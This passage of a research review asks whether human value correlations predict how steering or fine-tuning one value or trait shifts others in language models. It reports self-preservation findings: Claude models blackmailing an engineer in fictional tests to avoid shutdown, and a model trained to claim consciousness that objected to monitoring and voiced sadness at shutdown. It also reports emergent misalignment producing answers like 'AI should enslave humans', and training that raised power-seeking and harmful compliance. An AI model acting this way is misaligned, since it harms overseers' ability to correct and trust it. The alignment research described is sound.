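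The researchers told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. A judge then ranked each answer among texts with known scores, which placed it on a scale from −10 to 10. Because the judge considered one value at a time and the researchers did not centre the scores across values, the scores for several values could rise or fall together.

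Models differed widely in how far a prompt could lower a value. Prompts could shift Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 a long way in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their usual benevolence even when prompted to reject it strongly. In one example, the models were asked to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them and to decide whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. Gemini kept the money, Phi-4 suggested splitting it, and Claude declined to play the part. These tests measured how well prompts controlled the targeted value, but not how changing it affected the model's other values.

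The experiments that targeted several values show more about how values are related. When the model was prompted to reject both conformity and hedonism, which lie far apart on the circle, one of them usually fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly. In another experiment, each prompt set five values: one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value dominated, and the negative instructions mostly weakened a value without reversing it. For example, when universalism was set strongly positive and the neighbouring value of benevolence strongly negative, benevolence tended to end up near neutral. Conformity could fall under strong universalism even when it was set slightly positive.

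Both results fit the circle, and the fall in conformity is closer to an absolute loss than anything in the centred scores. But each prompt changed five values, so universalism may not have caused the fall on its own. The prompts also asked the models to portray a person, so the results may reflect what the models learned about people more than the models' own priorities.

### Steering through a conversation

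All these tests scored separate answers, but people usually talk to a chatbot for several turns. Kim and colleagues told Gemma 3 and Qwen3-32B at the start of a conversation either to value benevolence strongly or to reject it strongly, then asked 100 questions. In both cases, the instruction's effect gradually faded towards neutral.

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had two models talk for ten turns, one as the assistant and one as a user with its own values. The conversations involved a choice between self-direction and security or between universalism and power. The researchers steered three assistant models with prompts or activation directions, while the user pushed towards the same value or the opposing one.

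Without steering, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the steering and the user pushed towards opposing values, the side that matched this leaning won in 39 of 48 cases. Prompts often lost their effect over the conversation. In one condition, both the prompt and the user pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards power, yet by the seventh turn the model favoured universalism again. Activation steering kept its effect better but sometimes made the text incoherent. When it pushed Qwen3-14B towards security, the model fell into repetitive loops, and its coherence score dropped from about 84 out of 100 to 25 or less.

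This experiment might seem ideal for testing compensatory change, because it uses two pairs of opposing values. However, the researchers scored each turn by subtracting one value from its opposite:

score = self-direction − security

Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that this score cannot show which of the two values moved, and they recommend tracking each value separately. The researchers made each steering direction by subtracting the average activations for examples of the opposing value from those for examples of the target value. Adding that direction therefore pushes the model away from the opposing value as well as towards the target, so even a measured fall in the opposing value would not be spillover.

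### Which of the four predictions steering has tested

The best evidence from steering is that, in two models without instruction tuning, values near the target gained more than values across the circle, provided that the steering direction came from differences in activations. This supports the prediction that compatible values rise, but only relative to opposing values, because their raw changes are unpublished. The prediction that opposing values fall has not yet been tested in absolute terms with only one value as the target.

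Centring also makes it harder to test whether unrelated values stay the same. A centred score of zero means that the value moved as much as the averages would predict, which could be a rise of ten points. It would be better to publish the raw effects and repeat the experiment with random directions of the same strength. If random directions moved the unrelated values just as much, the change would be drift and not evidence of how the target relates to them.

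Adding a direction changes a model only while the steering is on, so it cannot test the prediction that changes fade once their cause is gone. The 100-question conversations come somewhat closer, because Kim and colleagues gave their instruction only in the first turn and its effect then faded. However, the instruction presumably stayed in the models' context, so the cause was still present.

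## What fine-tuning a model towards one value does to the rest

Unlike steering, fine-tuning makes lasting changes to a model, so it more closely resembles lasting value change in people. But not all fine-tuning changes a model's values.

### When training changes values at all

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during training. They began with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families that had so far learned only to predict text. At each stage, they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

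Imitation training changed the answers quickly. The researchers used two popular datasets, neither meant to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier version of ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat made the smaller Llama model's answers 38 percentage points more neutral, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely affected neutrality but raised support by 15 points. These results reflect the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

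A stance on immigration is an attitude rather than a broad value. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also made models more supportive on other topics, so they may simply have learned to agree with whatever a question proposed, which would be drift.

Bhatia and colleagues then compared three methods of preference training. PPO trains a separate program to score answers and trains the model to earn high scores without changing much from its original state. DPO and SIMPO learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They report that training on two standard preference datasets changed the model's values little or not at all. They attribute this to the small "value gap" in the data, meaning the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style or length but express much the same values.

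The formula for DPO shows why the gap should matter. Training tries to increase this difference:

log (probability of preferred answer now / at start) − log (probability of rejected answer now / at start)

Suppose both answers support immigration equally. If the model becomes more supportive of immigration, both terms rise by about the same amount and the difference between them stays the same, so training doesn't reward the change in stance.

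To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The table shows the reported percentage-point change in the smaller Llama model's support for immigration. In the last column, the supportive answer was always the preferred one.

| Method | Standard preference data | Data with a clear value gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
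| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SIMPO | +18 | +15 |

Only the DPO results support the value-gap explanation. The comparison is rough, because the models in the two columns may have had different imitation training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes under PPO to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. They say the changes under SIMPO were small because it stops changing the model once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one. Standard data did not always produce small changes, though. On climate change, it raised support by 27 points under SIMPO and 20 under PPO.

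Still, the models mostly kept the stances they had learned from imitation training, even after the preference training that followed. This is relevant to the prediction that a change in values fades once its cause is gone, because the imitation training had already ended.

### Training on answers to a value questionnaire

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on Schwartz's values in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten values and asked three models, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, to rate the statements from 1 to 6. For each value, they then trained a separate version of each model to lower that value. The training examples gave every statement about the target value a rating of 1 and kept the model's original ratings for all other statements.

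On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average. Ratings of the other values changed by 0.18 points in Qwen3, 0.31 in Falcon3 and 0.56 in Llama 3.1. These figures are averages of the size of each change, regardless of direction, so they can't show whether compatible values fell and opposing ones rose.

The observed changes do limit how strong a circular pattern could have been. If the ten values are evenly spaced, the formula for side effects predicts an average change in the other nine of about 0.61 × *b* × the change in the target. Matching the observed changes would require a *b* of about 0.12 for Qwen3, 0.23 for Falcon3 and 0.39 for Llama 3.1. Random variation in the answers also adds to the average, so the part due to the circle was probably smaller. The researchers had trained the other values to stay put, so this isn't a fair test of how far values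 move together in models. It does show that a developer can lower a model's questionnaire score on one value without moving the other scores very far.

Nie and colleagues tested whether the training affected more than ratings, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict that someone who cared less about that value would give. For example, refusing to lend money to a struggling friend looks worse to someone who gives little weight to security. Models trained to lower a value shifted towards the expected verdicts by an average of 5 points for Falcon3, 11 for Llama 3.1 and 19 for Qwen3, on a scale that gives partial credit for moving to a third, intermediate verdict.

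Conformity was an exception. Its ratings fell, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back, while statements about most other values described things to do. When the researchers rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models. When they made the universalism statements less active, Qwen3's shift of 15 points towards the expected verdicts became a shift of 12 points away from them. The wording of the examples, which Schwartz's circle does not cover, thus affected behaviour about as much as the choice of value did.

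The researchers also had the models play text adventures that award points for completing goals and record harmful choices. Making the models value achievement less reduced both the points and the harmful choices in all three models. The drop in harmful choices fits the circle, where concern for others lies opposite achievement. However, a model that values winning less also has less reason to harm anyone for points, even if its concern for others hasn't changed.

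Lowering power should have had a similar effect, since power is next to achievement and also opposes concern for others. But harmful choices fell in two models and rose in Llama 3.1. Nie and colleagues point out that their power statements were about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, not the kind of power-seeking measured in the games.

### Training on a whole value profile

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, studied how a model's values affect its tendency to do harm. They fine-tuned 154 versions of Llama 2 on different profiles of the ten values. In 14 extreme profiles, one value or one higher-order group had the top score and all the other values had the lowest. The other 140 profiles came from real people in a European survey. They trained each version to write arguments that fitted its profile and to rate how far it agreed with statements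 about values.

Given ten attempts to complete a provocative sentence, these models produced at least one toxic completion 31% of the time on average, compared with 17% for the original model, even though almost none of the arguments they were trained on were toxic. When the researchers described the profiles in a prompt instead of training on them, the rate was 18%, so much of the increase may have come from the training and not from the values. After training on unrelated material, the rate varied widely, from 5% for one set of general instructions to 18% for a set of dialogue summaries.

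Every version had a target for all ten values, so the study can't show whether raising one value moves the others. It does show links between values and harmful behaviours, some of which match human psychology. Models that gave more weight to hedonism complied with more requests for sexual content, and those that gave more weight to power produced more hate speech and discrimination.

Models that valued universalism more were more willing to help with deception, and those that valued power more were less willing. It makes sense that the two links run in opposite directions, since the values are on opposite sides of the circle, but most people would expect the reverse pattern. Choi and colleagues suggest that the universalist models may have complied for the sake of a greater good, but they say the result needs further study.

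Some results don't fit a circle. If a circle explained a behaviour, the behaviour should become more common with values on one side and less common with values on the other. Models that valued universalism, hedonism or conformity complied more with requests for political campaigning, some of it unethical. If the values are evenly spaced, these three are between 108 and 144 degrees apart, so no half of the circle contains them all. Hate speech increased with power but decreased with achievement, which is next to power on the circle.

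The training arguments explain some of these oddities. Many of the arguments labelled with power were about the need to prevent violence, which may be why models that valued power were less willing to help with violence and terrorism. The arguments about stimulation included a debate over police entrapment in which both sides took a hard line on crime, and models that valued stimulation were less willing to help with illegal activity. Coming to value excitement more would be unlikely to make a person stricter about crime. The models seem to have learned opinions that happened to appear alongside a value in the data.

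Choi and colleagues also told models to disregard a value associated with a particular harm. When the trained models were told to disregard universalism, their average harmfulness on deception requests fell from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, a larger drop than when they were told to be safe. This suggests the link between value and harm is real, but the experiment didn't include an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, and any instruction to set a value aside might make a model more cautious.

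### Training for traits such as empathy and creativity

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to express 15 qualities, one at a time, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. For each quality, they took pairs of answers from existing preference datasets in which only one answer expressed it, and used DPO to train the models to prefer that answer. They then collected the models' answers to 6,360 writing prompts on political issues and had another model list the values expressed in each answer.

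Related values often appeared together, such as fairness in models trained for justice and innovation in models trained for creativity. This resembles the predicted rise in compatible values, but these pairs are nearly synonyms. Empathy, understanding and respect appeared near the top of the list for most target values, even humour, so their appearance is better described as drift.

Prompting may also have caused much of the pattern. In the models that already had chat training, fine-tuning alone raised the share of answers expressing the target quality from about 3% to about 4%. Instructing the models to express that quality, without fine-tuning, raised it to between 16% and 54%. The researchers measured most side effects with both fine-tuning and the instruction, so their results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

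The clearest side effect was that training towards each of the 15 qualities made the models more likely to express empathy and to validate the user's feelings or opinions. The researchers compared these models only with the originals, not with models trained on a random selection of the same data, so the general style of the data could be responsible. If a change accompanied every possible shift in people's values, it would suggest a problem with the questionnaire, but in models it may be a real effect of training.

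Training for most positive qualities, such as honesty and empathy, made the models refuse more of 500 harmful requests. Training for violence or deception made them refuse fewer, and training for creativity reduced refusals even more. The circle could explain the creativity result, because creativity belongs with self-direction, which lies opposite conformity and security. A simpler explanation is that a model told to be creative may be more likely to attempt whatever it is asked to write, and the researchers counted any reasonable attempt as compliance.

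### Changes that spread to the whole character

Narrow training sometimes has much wider effects. One example is the insecure-code result already mentioned, which Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2026 as emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some newer models did so for as many as half of the questions.

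Part of this looks like movement along a human value axis, since a wish to dominate people suggests more weight on power and less on benevolence and universalism. Other features are harder to explain that way:

- *Most answers stayed normal.* When a person's values shift a little, we would expect a slight change in many decisions. GPT-4o instead gave ordinary answers most of the time and extreme ones the rest of the time, as if it sometimes switched to another character.
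- *The training had no obvious link to power.* Writing flawed code doesn't bring status or control, and the effect vanished when the user had asked for the flaws.

In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who worked on the study and directs the research group TruthfulAI, favours a similar explanation, that fine-tuning sometimes changes which character the model plays. He also says that stronger models are more vulnerable. Researchers could test whether the values themselves had moved along an axis by measuring all ten in the trained model. A shift towards self-enhancement should leave tradition and stimulation roughly unchanged, while a switch to a villain could change them in whatever way villains in the training text differ from ordinary people.

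Chua and colleagues (2026) found a broad but less sinister change when they trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. The model then expressed wishes that were not in the training examples. It objected to having its reasoning monitored, said it wanted a lasting memory and more autonomy, and expressed sadness about being shut down. It still remained cooperative and helpful.

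The wish for autonomy belongs to self-direction, while the wish to continue existing is closer to security, which is roughly opposite on the value circle. A shift towards one side of the circle would therefore not raise both. But the two wishes fit together as a character, because many stories portray conscious machines that want to be free and fear being switched off. The persona selection model would predict this kind of change, but research on human values could not have, since there are no data on people who come to believe that they are conscious.

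### Changes that stay narrow

Anthropic's attempts to improve its Claude models show the opposite problem. The company had found that Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to prevent this.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. Misbehaviour across three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an added instruction that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI resisted the temptation in both sets of examples, so the sets differed in how it explained its choice.

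The best instruction also asked for honesty, openness about uncertainty, respect for rules and deference to people's final decisions. So the better examples may have worked partly because they showed more good traits, not only because they gave reasons.

Even when training on near-copies of the tests improved the model's results on them, it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and led to better results in the broader audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour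 was 19%.

The effects of character training can also depend on small cues. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. People's values don't usually change when someone calls them by a different name. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes more generally that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

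The comparison with people applies only if training changes a broad value. A model that resists blackmail only in scenarios like those it was trained on has learned a habit, and Schwartz's circle gives no reason to expect a habit to affect other values. A developer who finds no spillover after such training might wrongly conclude that the values are independent, when the target value had not changed broadly. To rule this out, the developer should first test the target value in situations unlike the training examples.

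The comparison with human values is also limited when fine-tuning changes a model's character broadly. Such changes can alter the model's beliefs about itself and its attitude to being monitored, neither of which is on the circle, and they can strengthen opposing values at the same time. A developer relying on the circle would check for a loss of ambition after training a model for kindness, but not for a new wish for lasting memory.

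No one has settled why training a model on code with unrequested flaws changes it so much, while training it on examples of resisting temptation changes it so little. One possible explanation is that some examples reveal more about character than others. Unrequested flaws in code suggest malice. Almost any AI assistant might decline to blackmail someone, so a refusal alone reveals little, but a careful explanation of the reasons reveals more. This would explain why including reasons helped, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

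Documents used earlier in training matter too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reward training. The researchers expected such documents to give the model a full picture of Claude's character, so that further training on a few traits would bring out the rest.

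*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the side effects of fine-tuning can depend on a model's earlier training. The researchers trained models on documents about how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models trained on different documents could go through identical fine-tuning and end up with different values. Schwartz's theory predicts much the same pattern of compatible and opposing values in people almost everywhere, whereas in these models the developers' choice of documents helped determine which values the same examples would teach.

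## Human trait correlations as a forecast of side effects in models

Most researchers who fine-tuned models towards a single value or trait measured the side effects first and looked for a psychological explanation afterwards. In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues instead started from correlations between human traits, used them to forecast each side effect, and compared the accuracy of this forecast with that of other forecasts.

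### Measuring the side effects

The 24 traits included agreeableness, narcissism, cooperation, power-seeking and caring about the user, as well as some with no clear human counterpart, such as claiming to be sentient. The researchers worked with three models. Two were versions of the small model Qwen3.5-9B, one with chat training and one without (the base model). The third was a much larger chat model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each trait in up to four ways:

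- an instruction in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation
- eight worked examples in the prompt
- imitation training on 50 sample answers
- reward training, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

To measure spillover, they compared each model's answers before and after the change:

1. The judge model discarded answers that revealed nothing about the trait in question and scored the rest from 0 to 100.
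2. The researchers converted each score *s* to log((*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 98 counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50 to 58.
3. They averaged the converted scores over at least 100 test questions and divided by their standard deviation, which puts all the traits on a common scale.
4. They subtracted the model's score before the change from its score afterwards.

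The judge scored each trait separately and the researchers did not centre the results, so a negative number means the trait fell in absolute terms.

The researchers made 240 attempts to raise a trait and excluded the 24 in which the target trait barely moved. Imitation training failed to raise agreeableness or caring about the user in either chat model, perhaps because chat training had already brought these traits close to the top of the scale. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a developer uses imitation training to make a chatbot kinder.

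In the remaining runs, the average side effect was typically about a quarter the size of the effect on the target (median ratio 0.27). The ratio was similar for all four methods and all three models, and runs that moved the target further also had larger side effects.

### From human correlations to a forecast

The researchers matched each trait to the nearest concept in human personality research and listed correlations between these concepts. In people, for example, spitefulness correlates at about −0.45 with honesty-humility, the tendency to be sincere, fair and modest. Claude Opus 5.5 then used the list to place each trait on six dimensions, such as empathy and rule-following, and calculated:

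predicted spillover from *A* to *B* = 0.8 × cos(angle between *A* and *B*) × reliability of *A* × reliability of *B*

The reliability was below 1 for traits with only a weak human counterpart. The formula is very similar to the one for the value circle, but it uses 0.8 instead of *b* and six dimensions instead of two.

The 24 traits form 276 pairs, but the list covered only 27 of them. The other predictions came from Claude's placement of the traits, so the forecast combines human data with a language model's extrapolation from that data.

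The researchers then correlated the predicted ranking of side effects with the observed ranking. For imitation training, the rank correlation was 0.32 across 1,909 side effects. It was 0.41 for the pairs most strongly correlated in people, but that group had only 58 side effects, so the difference could easily be chance.

### What a rank correlation of 0.32 is worth

A more intuitive measure is how often a forecast correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen side effects is more positive. If predicted and observed effects follow a joint normal distribution, two standard formulas in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) give the answer. For a rank correlation of 0.32, with angles in radians, the steps are:

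1. Convert it to an ordinary correlation: 2 × sin(π × 0.32 / 6) = 0.334.
2. Find the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order: (2/π) × arcsin(0.334) = 0.216.
3. Since the two shares add up to 1, the share in the right order is (1 + 0.216) / 2 = 0.61.

The human forecast thus gets the order right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table gives the same calculation for the other forecasts of what imitation training does.

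| Forecast | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| Drift: the average effect of training for other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reward training for the same trait, same model | 0.42 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without a theory | about 0.35 | 62% |
| Neutral training that targets no trait | 0.34 | 62% |
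| Human correlations | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's prediction of its own changes | about 0.24 | 58% |

On the same normal assumption, human correlations explain about 11% of the variation in a model's side effects, and one model's results explain about 50% of another's, so human psychology captures roughly a fifth of the predictable variation. Hunter and colleagues estimate roughly half, because the three models' side effects correlated with one another at only about 0.69. Their estimate holds for the correlations themselves, but the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation.

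The human forecast and asking Claude for a prediction without giving it a theory worked about equally well, and neither requires experiments. Claude has read a great deal about human psychology and may have drawn on it anyway, so this result doesn't show that human psychology is useless. Testing a system prompt was considerably more accurate and takes only a little more work, since the developer just has to write an instruction and score the answers.

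Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, also found that one model's results are a good guide to another's. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates fell close to a single straight line for all five models. A line fitted to four models typically explained 67% of the variation in the fifth for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. However, the study predicted how one trait spreads to new subjects, which is probably easier to predict than how it affects other traits.

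### Drift towards the base model

Drift predicted side effects as accurately as system prompts did, even though it doesn't depend on which trait the developer is targeting. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, training for other traits lowered caring about the user by an average of 0.99 standard deviations, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and claims of sentience by 0.72. Training on neutral answers moved all three traits in the same directions, but by smaller amounts.

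Overall, these shifts made the chat model more like its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions, and at 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. They suggest that almost any further training partly undoes the effects of chat training.

The choice of training answers may also contribute. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on neutral answers from three other models. In one case, Llama's traits moved strongly towards those of the model that wrote the answers (a correlation of 0.90). They moved clearly in another (0.71), but in the third they moved no more than chance would produce (0.38).

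In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found similar erosion when they trained chat models on new facts. Scores on tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions fell by an average of 35 points, and the models' answers became at most half as long. To prevent this, the researchers had each model answer some general instructions before training, then kept it close to those answers while it learned the facts. Across five tests, this cut the average loss from 28.1 points to 2.4. They measured abilities rather than traits, but if the method also works for traits, a developer could prevent much of the drift without having to predict it.

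Drift has little in common with the rebound among the Ingrian Finns. The migrants' values returned towards their earlier levels over time, whereas drift happens only while a developer is training the model, and it affects traits the developer isn't targeting.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses "rebound" for a different effect, in which models trained to be safe quickly return towards their original behaviour when researchers train them in the opposite direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this pull to the much greater volume of text in the original training, and says more deeply aligned models revert faster. If the same pull causes drift, a change made by fine-tuning could fade, but it would fade because of later training, not because the fine-tuning ended.

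Drift may also make the human forecast look worse than it is. Human correlations can predict only the side effects that depend on the target, but Hunter and colleagues compared the forecast with total spillover, including drift. A fairer test would subtract each trait's drift first. That would probably lower the 0.71 figure for the other models, since some of their agreement may come from similar drift.

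### Where the human forecast went wrong

Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, so the forecast was that training for cooperation would strengthen both traits and make the models less punitive and less willing to help with harmful requests. Instead, averaged over the three models, agreeableness and caring about the user each fell by 0.52, punitiveness rose by 0.62, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84. Across all the side effects of cooperation training, the forecast had a rank correlation of −0.44 with the results, so the opposite forecast would have been more accurate.

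Drift towards the base model could explain some of this, because the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B became less caring and more compliant under most kinds of training. But compliance and punitiveness rose in all three models, and drift can't explain the rise in the base model itself. The models may have learned to cooperate with whoever is asking, even when the user wants help attacking, sabotaging or taking revenge on someone, as in the harmful requests. Learning to cooperate would not explain why the models also became more punitive.

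The forecast was also poor for traits with no clear human counterpart. Its correlation with the observed effects was between 0.49 and 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, but −0.14 for self-preservation. This gap matters because training for harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait. Training a model to claim sentience raised it by 1.10, and training for rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

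Even among ordinary traits, the forecast missed some large effects. Training models to sound more certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations on average, but the forecast was almost no change.

### One-way side effects

A correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, so a forecast based on correlations has to predict that raising *A* affects *B* as much as raising *B* affects *A*. The models often behaved differently:

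| Trained trait | Measured trait | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty-humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |

A developer who tested only the first of these effects would think the human forecast was almost perfect. The effects involving spitefulness were similarly one-sided. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43 and compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training for narcissism did not raise it at all.

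Hunter and colleagues tested how well the effect of *B* on *A* predicts the effect of *A* on *B*. The rank correlation was 0.56 for reward training but only 0.18 for imitation training. Training a test model to be power-seeking and seeing which harmless traits rise with it is therefore not a reliable way to decide which traits to avoid in imitation training. A harmless trait can raise power-seeking even if power-seeking does not raise that trait.

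Differences in how common the traits are could explain some of the asymmetry, if training selects among human-like characters. Suppose that 40% of the characters a model could portray seek power, 10% are spiteful, and 8% are both. If training selects a spiteful character, the chance that the character seeks power doubles from 40% to 80%. Selecting a power-seeking character also doubles the chance of spite, but only from 10% to 20%. Human data could help predict such differences if researchers used the frequency of each combination of traits as well as the correlations. These data would still not explain why training for narcissism had no effect on spitefulness.

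### Three groups of traits

The researchers also looked for groups of traits that tended to change together, whichever trait they had targeted. They ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, leaving out those about taste, safety behaviour or style of reasoning. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation:

- *Grandiosity and power.* Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, a taste for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy rose and fell together.
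- *Kindness.* Agreeableness and caring about users and animals moved together, and punitiveness, spitefulness and neuroticism moved the other way.
- *Honesty and rules.* This group contained honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The same three factors appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92 (0.85 conventionally counts as a match). They make some psychological sense, since kindness and spite are at opposite ends of one factor. Sycophancy is a surprise in the first group because flattery and boasting seem very different, though both involve saying something more impressive than the truth.

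On Schwartz's circle, concern for others is opposite power. In these models, the two belong mainly to separate factors, and the method makes the factors uncorrelated. So the opposite of kindness in the models is closer to spite than to ambition. This is evidence against a strong trade-off between caring and power-seeking, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, because a trait can also contribute to factors other than its main one.

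The researchers found even less opposition inside a model. Using an earlier set of traits, they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B towards each of 24 traits and measured how its activations shifted. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosines between 0.09 and 0.84, largely because the shifts shared a component. Even after the researchers removed that component, the shifts for traits that should be opposites pointed apart no more than those for randomly chosen pairs.

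### Forecasting values instead of traits

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a similar forecasting problem with values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four base models towards 49 of them, one at a time, using both imitation and preference training. To measure side effects, they gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, each serving a different value.

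Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training a model for one would raise the other. The rank correlation with the results was 0.05, equivalent to putting 52% of pairs in the right order. Comparing the model's activations worked much better. The researchers built a direction for each value from the activations on answers that supported or opposed it. The similarity between these directions predicted side effects with a rank correlation of 0.45, equivalent to putting about 65% of pairs in the right order.

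The researchers also tested three ways of grouping the values, measuring how much better each was than random grouping at putting values with similar side effects together. Groups based on the activations of one model, which the researchers had not used in the training experiments, scored 2.61 standard deviations above chance. Groups based on theories of human values, including Schwartz's, scored 1.62, and groups based on descriptions scored 0.95. The human categories therefore captured some of the pattern, but less than the model's activations did.

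Side effects between these values also seem more symmetric than those between Hunter and colleagues' traits. When Liu and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, the averages correlated at 0.89 with the original effects. If the two directions had been unrelated, the correlation would have been about 0.71.

This study is closer to value change, but it's a poor test of compensatory change. The values come from a description of how Claude should behave, so they probably include few like power or hedonism. The forced choices also require a trade-off.

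### Limits of the human data

The claim about value change needs evidence about how Schwartz's values change within a person. The human correlations that Hunter and colleagues used instead describe how personality traits differ between people. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) explain in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that a relationship found across people can reverse within each person. Suppose that coffee makes everyone who drinks it more neurotic, but calm people drink more of it because they worry less about their health. Across people, drinking more coffee would then go with lower neuroticism, although each extra cup raises it. They also cite a study by Hamaker and colleagues in which extraversion and neuroticism showed a different pattern between people than within the same people over time.

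Claude helped build the forecast, which adds uncertainty. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 smaller models 272 people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had the models predict those people's answers to six others. The models reproduced the human correlations between questionnaires but made them too strong. If Claude exaggerated all the correlations equally, the rank correlation of 0.32 would not change, because it depends only on order. Uneven exaggeration could raise or lower it.

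Much of the human evidence also comes from questionnaires, whereas Hunter and colleagues scored what the models wrote in response to practical questions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that the traits chat models report in themselves correlate much as people's do, but that these self-reports can differ from the models' behaviour. Human correlations might therefore predict a model's questionnaire answers better than they predict its behaviour.

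Imitation training used only 50 examples for each trait, and the Qwen models were trained on each example once. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model a single time, so they can't tell whether a side effect is real or due to chance. They also acknowledge that natural answers always express more than one trait. If the sample answers for cooperation were brisk, the models may have become less caring because they copied the tone. A larger training set with more varied answers might produce different side effects.

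A more direct test would base the forecast on how people's values change over time, but no published study appears to have done this. Abootorabi and colleagues compared models with Schwartz's theoretical circle. Kang and colleagues, in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), compared their models' causal graphs with a reference graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory, so their results don't show how the models differ from measured human change. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses repeated surveys of human values, but to train models to predict how groups of people will answer the next survey.

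The forecast could depend heavily on which human data we use. In Vecchione's Italian study, people who gave self-transcendence a higher priority at any one time tended to give self-enhancement a lower one, but changes in the two were not significantly related. Based on the first result, we would expect a model to lose ambition as it becomes kinder, whereas based on the second, we would expect its ambition to hardly change.
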